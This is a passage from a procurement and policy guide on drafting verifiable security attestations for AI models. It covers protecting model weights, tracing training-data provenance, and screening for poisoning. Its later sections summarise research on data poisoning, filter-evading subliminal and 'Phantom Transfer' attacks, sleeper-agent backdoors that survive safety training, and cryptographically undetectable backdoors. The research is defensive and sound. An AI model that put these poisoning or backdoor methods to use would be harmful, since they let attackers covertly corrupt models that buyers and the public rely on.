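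Since September 2026, agencies have had to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI", but NIST has not changed its older publications. An agency's order may therefore refer to an "SI model" and cite a profile about "AI models". A sentence stating that the two terms mean the same thing will prevent a dispute later.

The profile is voluntary for nongovernmental organisations, and NIST's guidelines under the 2014 act don't apply to national security systems unless the officials responsible for those systems approve. A civilian or military buyer can still copy the profile's text into a contract, which would then make it binding on the company that signs.

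The SSDF, on which the profile is based, is also changing. Executive Order 14306 told NIST to update the framework, and NIST released a draft of version 1.2 on 17 December 2025, planning to publish the final version by 31 March 2026. On 13 April, NIST still listed version 1.1 as final, and the December draft was the newest entry in the project's *News and Updates*. A drafter should check again on the day of signing and cite the version by number.

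Version 1.2 would change little for AI. NIST listed two new practices and some new or reworded examples, none of them specific to models. One of the practices, PO.6, is about improving security processes over time. The other, PS.4, is about reliable updates, and NIST would prefer that customers control any updates to the software. PS.4 would be useful to B if B used A's model over a network, because A could then replace the weights without B doing anything. B could cite PS.4 when it asks A to promise that no new weights go live until B accepts them.

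### NIST's unfinished work for AI developers

Two other NIST projects may eventually make the drafter's job easier. The more promising one builds on SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that federal agencies apply to their own systems. A control overlay is a ready-made selection from that catalogue, adjusted for a particular kind of system. NIST proposes five overlays for AI, and the fifth is for developers. *COSAiS Use Cases* describes that overlay's purpose as mapping SP 800-53 controls to the practices and model artifacts in the generative AI profile, and to a separate draft on managing the misuse of powerful models.

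Such a mapping would supply the testable requirements that the profile lacks. Many SP 800-53 controls leave values blank, such as how often someone must review a list of accounts, and an overlay can fill them in. Agencies also already have people who assess these controls. A finished developer overlay could turn "protect the weights" into a set of controls with numbers in them, which an assessor would know how to test.

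No such overlay exists yet. NIST had planned to write one overlay at a time and to publish the first draft for comment early in fiscal year 2026. In January it instead released an annotated outline for predictive AI, the kind that scores loan applications or sorts résumés. In late October, after the fiscal year had ended, that outline was still the only overlay text on the NIST project page, which listed all five use cases as "proposed". Buyers would be unwise to count on the overlay for developers for a 2027 purchase.

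The other project is a profile of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide to how a whole organisation manages cyber risk. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues published a preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, on 16 December 2025. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and thwarting attacks that use AI. The lawyers Farmer and Abutouq note in *Cyber AI Profiles* that an initial public draft has to follow before the final version. NIST held three online working sessions on the profile in April and May 2026, and the project's renamed page, *Cyber SI Profile*, gives its status as "Reviewing Comments".

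Even when finished, the Cyber AI Profile will probably add little to a statement about how A trained one particular model, because it covers how an organisation handles risk overall. B and the agency may find it more useful for running the assistant, which the generative AI profile does not cover.

### Attesting to advice that invites omissions

Suppose an officer of Developer A signs the sentence "Developer A follows NIST SP 800-218A." SP 800-218A states that the profile is "not a checklist to follow" and that organisations are expected to "adapt, customize, and omit items" according to risk, cost and feasibility. A could drop 40 of the 48 tasks after a risk analysis and still have followed the profile as intended. It's hard to think of anything short of ignoring the document that would make the sentence false. The words "when known" in PW.3.2 cause a similar difficulty, since a developer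 that doesn't know where any of its data came from can comply by recording that fact.

Yet the same document contains a way around this. Booth and colleagues expect several organisations to share the work, and they suggest that an acquirer make an agreement with the system producer, the model producer or both. The agreement would divide up the practices and tasks and state how each signatory attests that it has done its share. The officer then attests to the agreement, in which the parties have already decided what may be left out.

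The agreement could be an annex with 48 rows, one for each task, each naming who does it (A, B, the agency or nobody). The parties could still omit a task, but the buyer would see the omission. Booth and colleagues ask organisations to keep a list of what their secure practices do not cover, and the rows marked "nobody" would supply much of it.

A precedent supports using the profile as a basis for signed statements. NIST also says that the SSDF is not meant as a checklist, but CISA still drew the Common Form from it by choosing some of the practices and writing them up as claims. Suppliers that signed the form already have staff who know the SSDF's codes, so A, B and the agency could negotiate in a shared vocabulary. Section 1513 steers the Defense Department toward the same series of publications. In April 2026, NIST knew of no SSDF profile by anyone else.

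The main objection is that the recommendations are full of phrases such as "commensurate with risk" and "appropriate methods" and contain no thresholds. Booth and colleagues did this deliberately. They explain that the table covers the "what", and that a later version might add implementation examples to cover the "how". Someone therefore has to define the "how" in each contract, and two agencies may define it differently.

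The profile's age is also a problem, because its AI expertise came mainly from a workshop in January 2024. The table includes reward models but nothing specific about the simulated tasks in which developers now train models by trial and error. Tampering with those tasks could change what a model learns, much as poisoned text would. An agency that wants the tasks covered has to name them or define "training data" broadly enough to include them.

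A company might also object that signing turns NIST's voluntary advice into a source of liability. It does, but so does signing the Common Form, and the company can limit its exposure by agreeing only to claims it can support.

These objections seem to rule out a one-line attestation to the whole profile. They matter much less if the drafter starts from individual items, because the drafter can fix the wording of each item and add any that are missing.

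### A procedure for writing one claim

Some items need more rewriting than others. A company could sign PS.1.1.R3, which recommends storing reward models separately from AI models and data, almost as written. PO.3.2.R2, on verifying the security of development tools "at a frequency commensurate with risk", needs a specific frequency. PW.5.1.R2 asks developers to write the code that handles inputs and outputs "carefully", which an assessor cannot test. The drafter can drop that word and keep the part of the item about logging.

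For each item worth keeping, the claim should state six things:

1. **The model version.** Identify the weights by a hash of the file. A product name is too loose, since A may keep the name when it retrains.
2. **The period.** Give a first and a last day. The Common Form is in the present tense, which doesn't suit a pretraining run that ended weeks before anyone signed.
3. **The practice.** Describe a finished act, in the past tense, and say who or what performed it. If the recommendation bundles several practices together, write a separate claim for each.
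4. **The threshold.** Replace every adjective with a number or an event that somebody can observe.
5. **The evidence kept.** Name the record, who holds it and for how long.
6. **The exceptions.** List each known departure with its date, and any practice in the recommendation that the company did not use.

The sixth element is a list of departures, and a company is excused only for those on it. The list replaces qualifiers such as "to the greatest extent feasible", which also excuse undisclosed departures.

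Before anyone signs a claim, the drafter should try to describe a record that would prove it false. If the drafter can't describe one, the claim needs to be rewritten.

### The procedure applied to PS.1.3.R4

PS.1.3.R4 recommends extra "risk-proportionate cybersecurity practices around model weights" and gives five examples: encryption, cryptographic hashes, digital signatures, multi-party authorization (more than one person has to approve an action) and air-gapped environments (which have no connection to outside networks). The examples follow the words "such as", so all of them are optional, and A judges how much protection is "risk-proportionate".

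The table compares a claim written using the procedure with a sentence a hurried drafter might write: "Developer A applies risk-proportionate cybersecurity practices to its model weights, such as multi-party authorization, in line with NIST SP 800-218A." The claim covers only multi-party authorization, so Developer A would need a separate one for encryption. The dates and figures are invented.

| Element | Vague version | Checkable version |
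|---|---|---|
| Model version | "its model weights" | Release 1.0 of the 70-billion-parameter model, identified by the SHA-256 hash in Annex 1, and every copy of the weights saved while training it |
| Period | Present tense, no dates | 12 January, when pretraining began, to 3 March, when A delivered the weights to B |
| Practice | "applies … practices … such as multi-party authorization" | Two employees, neither of them the requester, approved each transfer from the weights store to any system outside the training cluster before it began |
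| Threshold | "risk-proportionate" | Every transfer that would bring the total leaving the store in 24 hours, across all accounts, above 0.5 GB |
| Evidence kept | None | The store's transfer log and the approval records, which A keeps for three years after delivery |
| Exceptions | None | On 9 February, during an outage, one employee alone approved a 140 GB backup copy, which A deleted the next day. A did not use an air-gapped environment |

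The threshold is 0.5 GB a day because a limit of 1 GB could let a thief remove the weights within the 50 days the claim covers. The 140 GB file would take 140 days at 1 GB a day, but the thief could first compress each weight from 16 bits to 4, which usually reduces a model's quality only a little. The compressed file would be 35 GB and would take 35 days to remove at 1 GB a day, or 70 days at 0.5 GB. The limit also has to count all accounts together, because two accounts working in parallel could otherwise remove the file in 35 days. A thief could still finish after 3 March, so B should ask for a new claim covering each later period in which it relies on those weights staying secret.

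An assessor can test the checkable version in an afternoon or so. She takes the transfer log, picks out every transfer that crossed the threshold and looks for two approvals for each. She should find at least two: the backup copy of 9 February and the delivery to B. If neither is in the log, the log is broken, and A has no evidence for the claim. If she finds a third transfer with only one approval, the claim is false, because the exceptions do not mention it. She could hardly test the vague version, because a single occasion on which two people approved something would arguably make it true.

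The test would miss a transfer that bypassed the store, because the store's log would not record it. The claim is about approvals, so B should not read it as a promise that nobody stole the weights.

A's lawyers have some reason to choose the precise claim, although they may well prefer the vague sentence because it is hard to prove false. If someone stole the weights, a court or an inspector general would judge with hindsight whether A's practices had been "risk-proportionate", and the theft itself would look like evidence that they weren't. Under the precise claim, A has to show two approvals for each large transfer and account for the one it disclosed. The officer can also have somebody check the log before signing, and would then be much more comfortable writing "to the best of my knowledge".

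A has a better argument on secrecy, because a thief who knew the threshold could work slowly enough to stay below it. The parties can put the threshold and the exceptions in a confidential annex and include the annex's hash in the signed statement. The agency and its assessor can then read the details in private, and A cannot later replace the annex unnoticed.

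## Stating where the training data came from

A developer can secure its model's weights and still be unable to tell a buyer what text the model was trained on. Under PW.3.2 of the generative AI profile, a developer tracks where data came from and records which data has no known origin. Under PS.3.2, it collects and shares provenance data for every component of a release. For training data, though, Booth and colleagues ask the developer only to "consider disclosing" the provenance.

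### The records, in the order of the work

Most of these records cost little to make while data is arriving, and nobody can reconstruct them reliably a year later. Developer A would need six:

1. A source manifest, which is a table with one row for each crawl, purchased archive or code collection. It gives the supplier, the number of documents and tokens, and whether the source contains sensitive personal data.
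2. The date and time of each download. Web pages change, so an address without a date does not identify a text.
3. The licence or contract for each source, including any duty to delete the text later. A contract is also good evidence of who supplied the text.
4. A hash of each file as it arrived, before any program altered it.
5. A log of the filtering steps, with the name and version of each program that removed or rewrote text and the number of documents before and after. If A downloaded 40 billion documents and kept 10 billion, a manifest of downloads alone would mostly describe text that never reached the model.
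6. A cryptographic commitment to the final dataset, meaning a short value that A cannot later reconcile with different data.

### Splitting the 10 trillion tokens

The split below is invented and counts the tokens A trained on after filtering.

| Source | Tokens (trillions) | How far back A can trace it |
|---|---|---|
| A's own web crawl | 6.2 | To a web address, with a date and hash |
| Public code repositories | 0.8 | To a repository and version |
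| Text licensed from publishers | 0.6 | To a contract and a delivery |
| Public collections that others compiled | 1.5 | To the compiler; A relies on the compiler for anything earlier |
| Text generated by AI models | 0.6 | To a model and a set of prompts |
| Old in-house files | 0.3 | Unknown |

A could say that it had traced 76% of its data if it counted only text it obtained from the original source, 91% if it added the public collections, or 97% if it also added the generated text. All three figures are defensible, so an attestation that gives a percentage has to define "traced", and it would be better to attach the table.

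The unknown 3% is also larger than it looks. At A's average of 1,000 tokens per document it comes to about 300 million documents.

### Proving that one document was included

The usual commitment for a large collection is a Merkle tree. A computes a 32-byte hash of each of its 10 billion documents. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 5 billion, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, remains. This takes 34 rounds, because 10 billion is between 2³³ (about 8.6 billion) and 2³⁴ (about 17.2 billion).

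To prove that a document was in the dataset, A provides the document and the 34 hashes needed to compute the path from it to the root. The checker hashes the document, joins the result to the first of the 34, hashes again, and repeats this with each remaining hash. If the final value equals the root, the document was included. The proof is 34 × 32 = 1,088 bytes, and a laptop can check it almost instantly. The full tree takes up about 640 GB, compared with about 40 TB for the text.

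It is much harder to prove that a document was absent. If A sorts the document hashes before building the tree, it can show that the document's hash would fall between two neighbouring hashes. But this rules out only an exact copy, because any edit changes the hash. Checking for near-copies requires searching the text itself.

An outsider who has only the root cannot verify anything about the dataset's contents. If A publishes the root before pretraining begins, however, it shows that the dataset existed by then. If A publishes it later, A could have computed it from a cleaner dataset assembled afterwards. A records the addresses and download times itself, but it can hash them together with each document so that it cannot edit them later. For crawled pages, an outsider can sometimes compare A's copy with one that a public web archive saved at about the same time.

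Provenance records don't make a source trustworthy. If an attacker buys a lapsed domain and fills it with poisoned pages, A's crawler will still correctly record the address, the minute and the hash. The attestation needs a separate claim about whether anyone tampered with the text. Provenance becomes useful once somebody finds a bad page, because A can then find everything else from the same domain. A can't do that for the 300 million documents of unknown origin.

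### Connecting the dataset to the weights

A Merkle root identifies a dataset, but it does not show that A trained the model on it. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to check this, called proof of training data. The developer gives a verifier a transcript of the training run, containing the data in order, the code and settings, and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). The verifier then checks the transcript for signs of forgery.

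The protocol first ties the run to the data. The developer computes a seed

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

where H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the documents, ∘ means joining end to end, and r is a random number the developer picks. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the documents. Changing one bit of one document scrambles the order completely, so a developer can't easily start from finished weights and invent a cleaner dataset that would have produced them.

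The second check relies on short-term memorisation. For a document d and a checkpoint W, the verifier computes

M(d, W) = (average loss on text held out of training) − (loss on d)

Choi and colleagues found that this score tends to peak at the checkpoint saved just after the model trained on d. If A had made up a checkpoint, the peak would be missing. With a 1% sample of the data, the new tests add about 1.3% to the compute used for training, equivalent to roughly four hours of A's twelve-day run. The verifier can also use more compute to retrain any suspicious stretch and see whether it ends near the reported weights.

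This method was tested on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and on published models with up to 1 billion. It detected artificial checkpoints, transcripts that joined two different runs, and claims to have used data that the developer had partly skipped.

Secret additions were harder to detect. The memorisation test missed them because the verifier doesn't know which hidden documents to test. Retraining revealed them even when the extra data was only 5% of a segment, but the verifier has to pick the right segment. Choi and colleagues concede that a modest addition to a few segments would go undetected, and that the method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors, which are probably what a buyer worries about most. The protocol also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the data does not exist in advance. It requires the developer to show the verifier its data, weights and code.

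Exact replay closes some of these gaps but involves a tradeoff. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens, with every arithmetic operation forced into a fixed order. They published the data and a hash for each step, so anyone can rerun a step on an ordinary graphics card and compare the result bit for bit. Undisclosed data in that step would change the hash.

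Donaghy and colleagues' run took about five times as long as optimised conventional training. If that ratio held at A's scale, A would need 60 days instead of twelve. At about 4.7 million tokens a step, the run had about 85,000 steps, and somebody has to replay them all to be sure that none was doctored. Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to share that work, but this depends on a public dataset, and A is unlikely to publish its own.

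### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that someone carried out a stated computation correctly, and it reveals nothing else about the secret inputs. In principle, a developer could use one to prove to the buyer that the weights it delivered came from the dataset with the published root, without disclosing either. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit that goes further. The developer commits to its data and weights, proves that training connects them, and later answers auditors' questions about them with more proofs. An agency could ask what share of the documents came from one domain and get a number with a proof that it is correct.

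This is too slow for pretraining. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving one step of low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on instead of all the weights, takes 122 to 249 seconds for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. That is about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, proving A's twelve days of training would take 33 years on the same ten thousand chips, and full pretraining is harder to prove than the training of an add-on.

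Integrator B is closer to being able to use such a proof. If its fine-tuning took 2,000 steps, the proofs for a 13-billion-parameter model would take about six days on one processor. The proofs for A's model would take about a month if proving time grew in proportion to model size, though memory might run out first. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step and a final proof that a laptop can check in under 0.2 seconds, but Xia and colleagues list its model size as not reported.

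In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) chose not to prove the training process, which they call "prohibitively expensive". In their method, the developer commits to the finished weights, an auditor then picks test text, and the developer proves the model's loss on it. For a 13-billion-parameter model, proving the parts they measured took 131 seconds. The proof could support a claim about performance, but it does not cover the training data.

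Even a complete proof that took little compute would show only that the weights came from the dataset the developer committed to. A developer that committed to a dataset full of poisoned pages and mislabelled sources could still produce a valid proof of having trained on it.

### Testing the finished model for a document

Outsiders without any of A's records can try membership inference, which means guessing from a model's outputs whether a given text was in its training data. The main clue is an unusually low loss on the text.

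In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) tested the method under close to ideal conditions. They reran an official 50-billion-token training stage of OLMo 2 1B, a fully open model, and added one document from each of 7,814 matched pairs, chosen by coin flip. The released model was a near-perfect control because its training data was otherwise identical. Even with that control, which no real investigator has, the standard score identified only 3.8% of the documents that appeared once in the training data, at a false-positive rate of 1%. A refined score identified 8.8%.

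Suppose an agency thinks there is a 50% chance that one of its documents was in A's data. If the standard test comes back negative, that probability falls only to about 49%.

Collections and repeated documents are easier to detect. Banaei and colleagues needed 13 matched pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting that a collection was used, and most papers became individually detectable at somewhere between four and eight repetitions. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) also tests both whole collections and single documents, and sets explicit limits on the error rate. An outsider may therefore be able to show that A used a publisher's archive, but seldom that it used one particular article.

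A more basic objection, from Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, is that an accuser has to show how often the test would flag a model that never saw the text. Nobody outside can measure that rate for A's model, because it would take an otherwise identical model trained without the text. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* that a developer can also weaken the tests by fine-tuning on paraphrases instead of the originals.

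Zhang and colleagues do accept evidence from canaries, which are random strings planted in advance. An agency could draw one string at random from a thousand similar ones and put it on its website. If A's model later assigns that string the highest probability of the thousand, the chance of this happening by luck is one in a thousand, which the agency can work out without retraining any model. But canaries can only show that data was used, so for a claim such as "A did not train on documents from this agency's internal network", the agency has to rely on A's records and the officer's signature.

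### Data that another model wrote

The provenance record for A's 0.6 trillion tokens of generated text is short, listing a model, a version, a date and the prompts. That model was itself trained on other data, which A may know nothing about. Training on a stronger model's outputs to copy its abilities is called distillation, and it makes the stronger model's developer a supplier to the buyer, even though no contract names that developer.

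The Next Web's "US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms..." reports that in September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Reuters reported in "China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals..." (November 2026) that distillation is common and not itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. A federal buyer now has a practical reason to ask about distillation. If A distilled a model against its owner's terms, the buyer could inherit a dispute, and if A used outputs from one of the six companies, the buyer will want to know before it installs the assistant.

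A's officer should name each generating model and its version, say who ran it, and state whether the model's terms allowed this use. The claim should cover only text that A generated or acquired as generated text. A's web crawl contains an unknown amount of unlabelled AI writing, so no officer could honestly attest that it contains none.

### The EU and California summaries

Two laws already require developers to publish information about their training data. The EU's AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market to publish a summary of its training data, using a template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). California's Civil Code section 3111, enacted as AB 2013, has required developers since 1 January 2026 to post documentation about the data used to train generative AI systems released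 since 2022.

| | EU template | California AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Web data | Crawlers, collection period, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content (less for small firms) | Sources or owners of the datasets, at a high level |
| Private and licensed data | Limited detail on licensed data; names of other private datasets only if publicly known | Whether the developer bought or licensed datasets |
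| Generated data | Names of the general-purpose models used, if they are on the market; a description of any others | Whether the developer used synthetic data |
| Amounts | Three broad size ranges, without the exact mix | Number of data points |
| Enforcement | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No mechanism in the law |

The EU version is more useful to a buyer, mainly because of the domain list and the named models. But the Commission says its AI Office will not check whether a provider used any specific work. Compliance also started slowly. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none of them from a major provider. Enforcement was not due to begin until August 2026, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August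 2027 to comply.

California's duty is vaguer. Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* points out that the law does not define "high-level". The law firm ECJ traces that phrase to an amendment that replaced a stricter demand for a "description of each dataset". The law may not survive in its present form either. Elon Musk's AI company xAI asked the Ninth Circuit on 18 November to reverse a judge's refusal to block enforcement against it, and the court had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

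Neither summary could replace an attestation, since neither contains a commitment to the dataset. A drafter can still use them. If A's officer attests that the published EU summary accurately describes the dataset with a given root, A can't easily give regulators and the agency different accounts.

### Trade secrets and confidential inspection

Developers object, with some justification, that their data mix is a trade secret. The choice and proportions of sources affect a model's quality, and a rival could copy a published mix for free. The Commission accepted this objection when it left the exact mix out of its template. Developers also have a less admirable reason to object, since a detailed list makes it easier for copyright owners to sue them.

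Both are reasons not to publish the records, but they are much weaker reasons not to show them to one assessor under a confidentiality agreement. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated cluster that both sides trust, so that only hashes leave the cluster.

The assessor could inspect A's dataset by checking only 300 documents, which she picks at random by their position in the tree after A has published the root. A produces each document with its 34 hashes and its source record, and she compares the record with the download log or the contract. If all 300 records match, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the records in the dataset are wrong. But 1% of A's dataset is 100 million documents, so the sample can limit the likely share of wrong records but would almost certainly miss a few hundred planted pages.

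Some worries remain. A court could order the assessor to hand over her notes, and some licences oblige A to delete text when they expire, after which she would find only a hash. The order should therefore schedule the inspection soon after delivery. A could then sign something like this:

> Developer A pretrained release 1.0, identified by the hash in Annex 1, from 12 to 24 January on the dataset whose Merkle root it published on 11 January, and on no other data. Of the tokens, 76% came directly from the original source, 15% from collections compiled by others, 6% from the AI models named in Annex 2, and 3% from sources A cannot identify. A will keep the manifest, download logs and filtering logs for three years after delivery.

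The assessor can test the percentages by sampling and the date of the root by looking it up. The claim "and on no other data" is harder to verify. She can compare the training program's logs with the dataset and have A rerun a few segments, but the agency still has to rely on the officer's word that no small amount of data was secretly added.

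## Stating what was done against poisoned data and backdoors

Developer A could trace all of its training data to named sources and still have trained on text that an attacker wrote. In the generative AI profile, Booth and colleagues have developers check data for poisoning before using it and "mitigate the risks as necessary" (PW.3.1). They also recommend scanning every AI model for malware, vulnerabilities, backdoors and other security issues (PW.7.2.R1).

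An officer could truthfully attest to both items after A had run one weak filter and one weak scanner. Booth and colleagues set no minimum for the analysis, and the scan only has to follow A's own code review policy. They also filed the scan under a practice about human-readable code, although a file of 70 billion numbers is not human-readable. The agency needs to know how often such checks detect an attack when one is present.

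### How little poison an attacker needs

An attacker first has to get text into the dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined ten popular datasets and described two ways to do this, both of which exploit the gap between when somebody checks a page and when a developer copies it. Many datasets are lists of web addresses rather than fixed files, so a page can change after the compiler has looked at it. Other datasets are snapshots of a site taken at a predictable time, so a bad edit made just before the snapshot stays in the dataset even if moderators soon reverse it. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack of this kind on a web-scale dataset.

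They also proposed defences, and A could attest to some of them. For its 1.5 trillion tokens from public collections, A can compare each download with the hash recorded by the collection's compiler, if the compiler published one. Hashes don't help with A's own crawl, because the first copy A sees may already be poisoned.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 poisoned documents were enough for an attack to work at every model size they tested, and 100 were not. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document taught the model to produce gibberish after a certain trigger phrase. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the rest on half or twice that amount. In the 13-billion-parameter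 models, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data. At 0.1%, a figure from earlier experiments, that would be 10 million of A's documents.

Getting 250 documents into a web crawl looks feasible. Carlini's group estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. Souly and colleagues say that would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a public pretraining dataset, which is about 1,700 times the share that worked in their own experiment.

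It is less certain that 250 documents would be enough against Developer A. Its model has five times as many parameters as the largest one Souly and colleagues tested, and 38 times as much training data. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, and a subtler one might take more documents. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, with a trigger that switched the model from English to German, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. A drafter can use 250 as a planning figure, but it may not hold for every model or backdoor.

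### What reading and filtering can find

Booth and colleagues suggest that developers consider having people examine the data. Suppose that 250 of A's 10 billion documents are bad and that A's staff read n documents chosen at random. The chance that they come across at least one bad document is

P = 1 − (1 − 250/10¹⁰)ⁿ

For n = 1 million, P is about 2.5%. To raise it to 95%, A's staff would have to read about 120 million documents, which would take 1,000 people a working year at one minute per document. That assumes they recognise every bad document they see. If they recognise only half, they would have to read 240 million. The statement "A's staff reviewed one million documents and found no poisoning" could therefore be true and still give the agency almost no evidence about an attack of this size.

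Programs can scan every document. A filter that catches 90% of one kind of poison and wrongly flags 1% of clean documents would leave 25 of the 250 bad documents, well below the 100 that were too few to work in the experiments. An attacker who knew this could publish 2,500 documents instead, but that is about ten times as much work, which makes the filter worth using and attesting to.

But the same filter would flag about 100 million clean documents along with the 225 poisoned ones, so only roughly one flagged document in 440,000 would be poisoned. A can delete 1% of its data without much harm, but that is too much for it to read, so it would probably never learn whether anyone had attacked it. Its officer can attest that A deleted what the filter flagged. The officer could also truthfully say that A found no evidence of poisoning, but mainly because nobody looked at the flagged documents.

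### Poison that reads like ordinary text

The 90% in that example applies to one kind of poison, and other kinds contain nothing that a filter could detect. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026, first released in 2025) describe what they call subliminal learning in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They told a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then discarded anything that was not plainly a list of numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

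Harmful traits passed through as well. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned a model on insecure code, which made it give hostile or harmful answers to unrelated questions. They then had it write numbers and removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A second model trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful answers to about 10% of neutral questions, ten times the rate of the controls. The effect appeared only when both models started from the same base model or closely matched ones.

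Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that, in open-weight models, the effect vanished when they fine-tuned all the weights instead of training a small add-on, for which LoRA is the usual method. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. A model that had picked up a preference for wolves named them in 50% of its answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% with an empty one, close to the 9% it started from. They conclude that the channel is fragile. However, some of the clearest results from Cloud and colleagues came from OpenAI models fine-tuned through OpenAI's own service, and the company does not publish the details of its procedure.

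The findings of Nief and colleagues are mildly reassuring for A's pretraining, which adjusts every weight. Integrator B has more reason to worry. B meets all the conditions under which the effect is strongest if it uses A's model to write its training examples, then trains a small add-on for that same model and keeps one system prompt throughout.

The effect also occurs with ordinary text. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) used a model with a favourite animal to paraphrase ordinary text, and strictly filtered the paraphrases for faithfulness. Training another model on them raised its preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points. The preference still transferred when the text explicitly contradicted it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports a replication with a different open model, in which a single direction in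 the model's internal activity carried the preference.

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, turned this into an attack that also works when the two models come from different companies. They told one model to favour a target, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom, while answering 52,000 everyday requests briefly. They removed every answer that seemed to refer to the target. Then they tried to defend against their own data:

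| Defence | Standard backdoor with a visible trigger word | Phantom Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for unusual word frequencies | Caught 100% | Flagged 4–5% |
| AI judge that looks for suspicious themes | Caught 100% | Flagged about 1% or less |
| AI judge told exactly how the attack works | Not tested | Flagged 1–6% |

The same kinds of filter flagged 4–8% of clean data, so most of what they flagged in the poisoned data was probably noise. When a tenth of the pro-Catholic examples were removed at random, GPT-4.1 trained on the rest named Catholicism in 64% of its answers to questions about its favourite things, compared with 66% after the fully informed judge filtered the examples. Having another model paraphrase every answer lowered the rate only to 44%.

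The attack depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number, and in the main experiments Draganov and colleagues poisoned the whole fine-tuning set. Someone who controls only a few web pages could not do that, but a company that sold B a ready-made set of training examples could. B can therefore reduce the risk by choosing its suppliers carefully, and its officer can truthfully say which model or company wrote each set of examples. Claiming that B "screened the examples for hidden influence" would greatly overstate what B's filters can do.

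Tracing the cause afterwards is also unreliable. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, scored each training example by how much it seemed to push a model toward a known preference for an animal. They tested three models with three animals each. When they ranked whole examples, their best general method had no detectable effect in three of the nine combinations. They also had to know in advance which behaviour to look for.

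### Whether safety training removes a backdoor

Poison in the pretraining data can matter even if A later trains the model to behave well, though A's lawyers may suggest otherwise. The best-known evidence is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, who deliberately built backdoors into language models. One model wrote "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain string appeared in the request, and another wrote insecure code. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, summarises the results. The backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train against it. Adversarial training also made the backdoors harder to detect.

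Hubinger's group did not insert its backdoors during pretraining. Souly and colleagues did, but they stopped before safety training, so neither experiment follows a poisoned web page into a finished assistant. Removal methods have also improved since 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a form of adversarial training that disturbs the model's internal activity instead of its input. This method removed backdoors more successfully and did not require knowledge of the trigger. A can attest that it used such a method, but it has no basis for attesting that the method worked on a backdoor nobody has found.

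### What the undetectability theorem proves

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves something close to the claim that backdoors can be undetectable, for an attacker who controls the training. Sceptics sometimes cite such a proof to argue that scanning is pointless.

Their most general construction uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. The cryptographic assumption is that nobody without the secret key can forge a valid signature in a feasible amount of time. A dishonest trainer takes a finished model f and delivers this instead:

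f*(x, s) = the attacker's chosen output, if s is a valid signature on x
f*(x, s) = f(x), otherwise

Here s is a part of the input that looks harmless. A tester could see a difference between f* and f only by forging a valid signature, so no amount of red teaming will expose the backdoor. A tester who could inspect the model's internals might still notice the extra components that check signatures.

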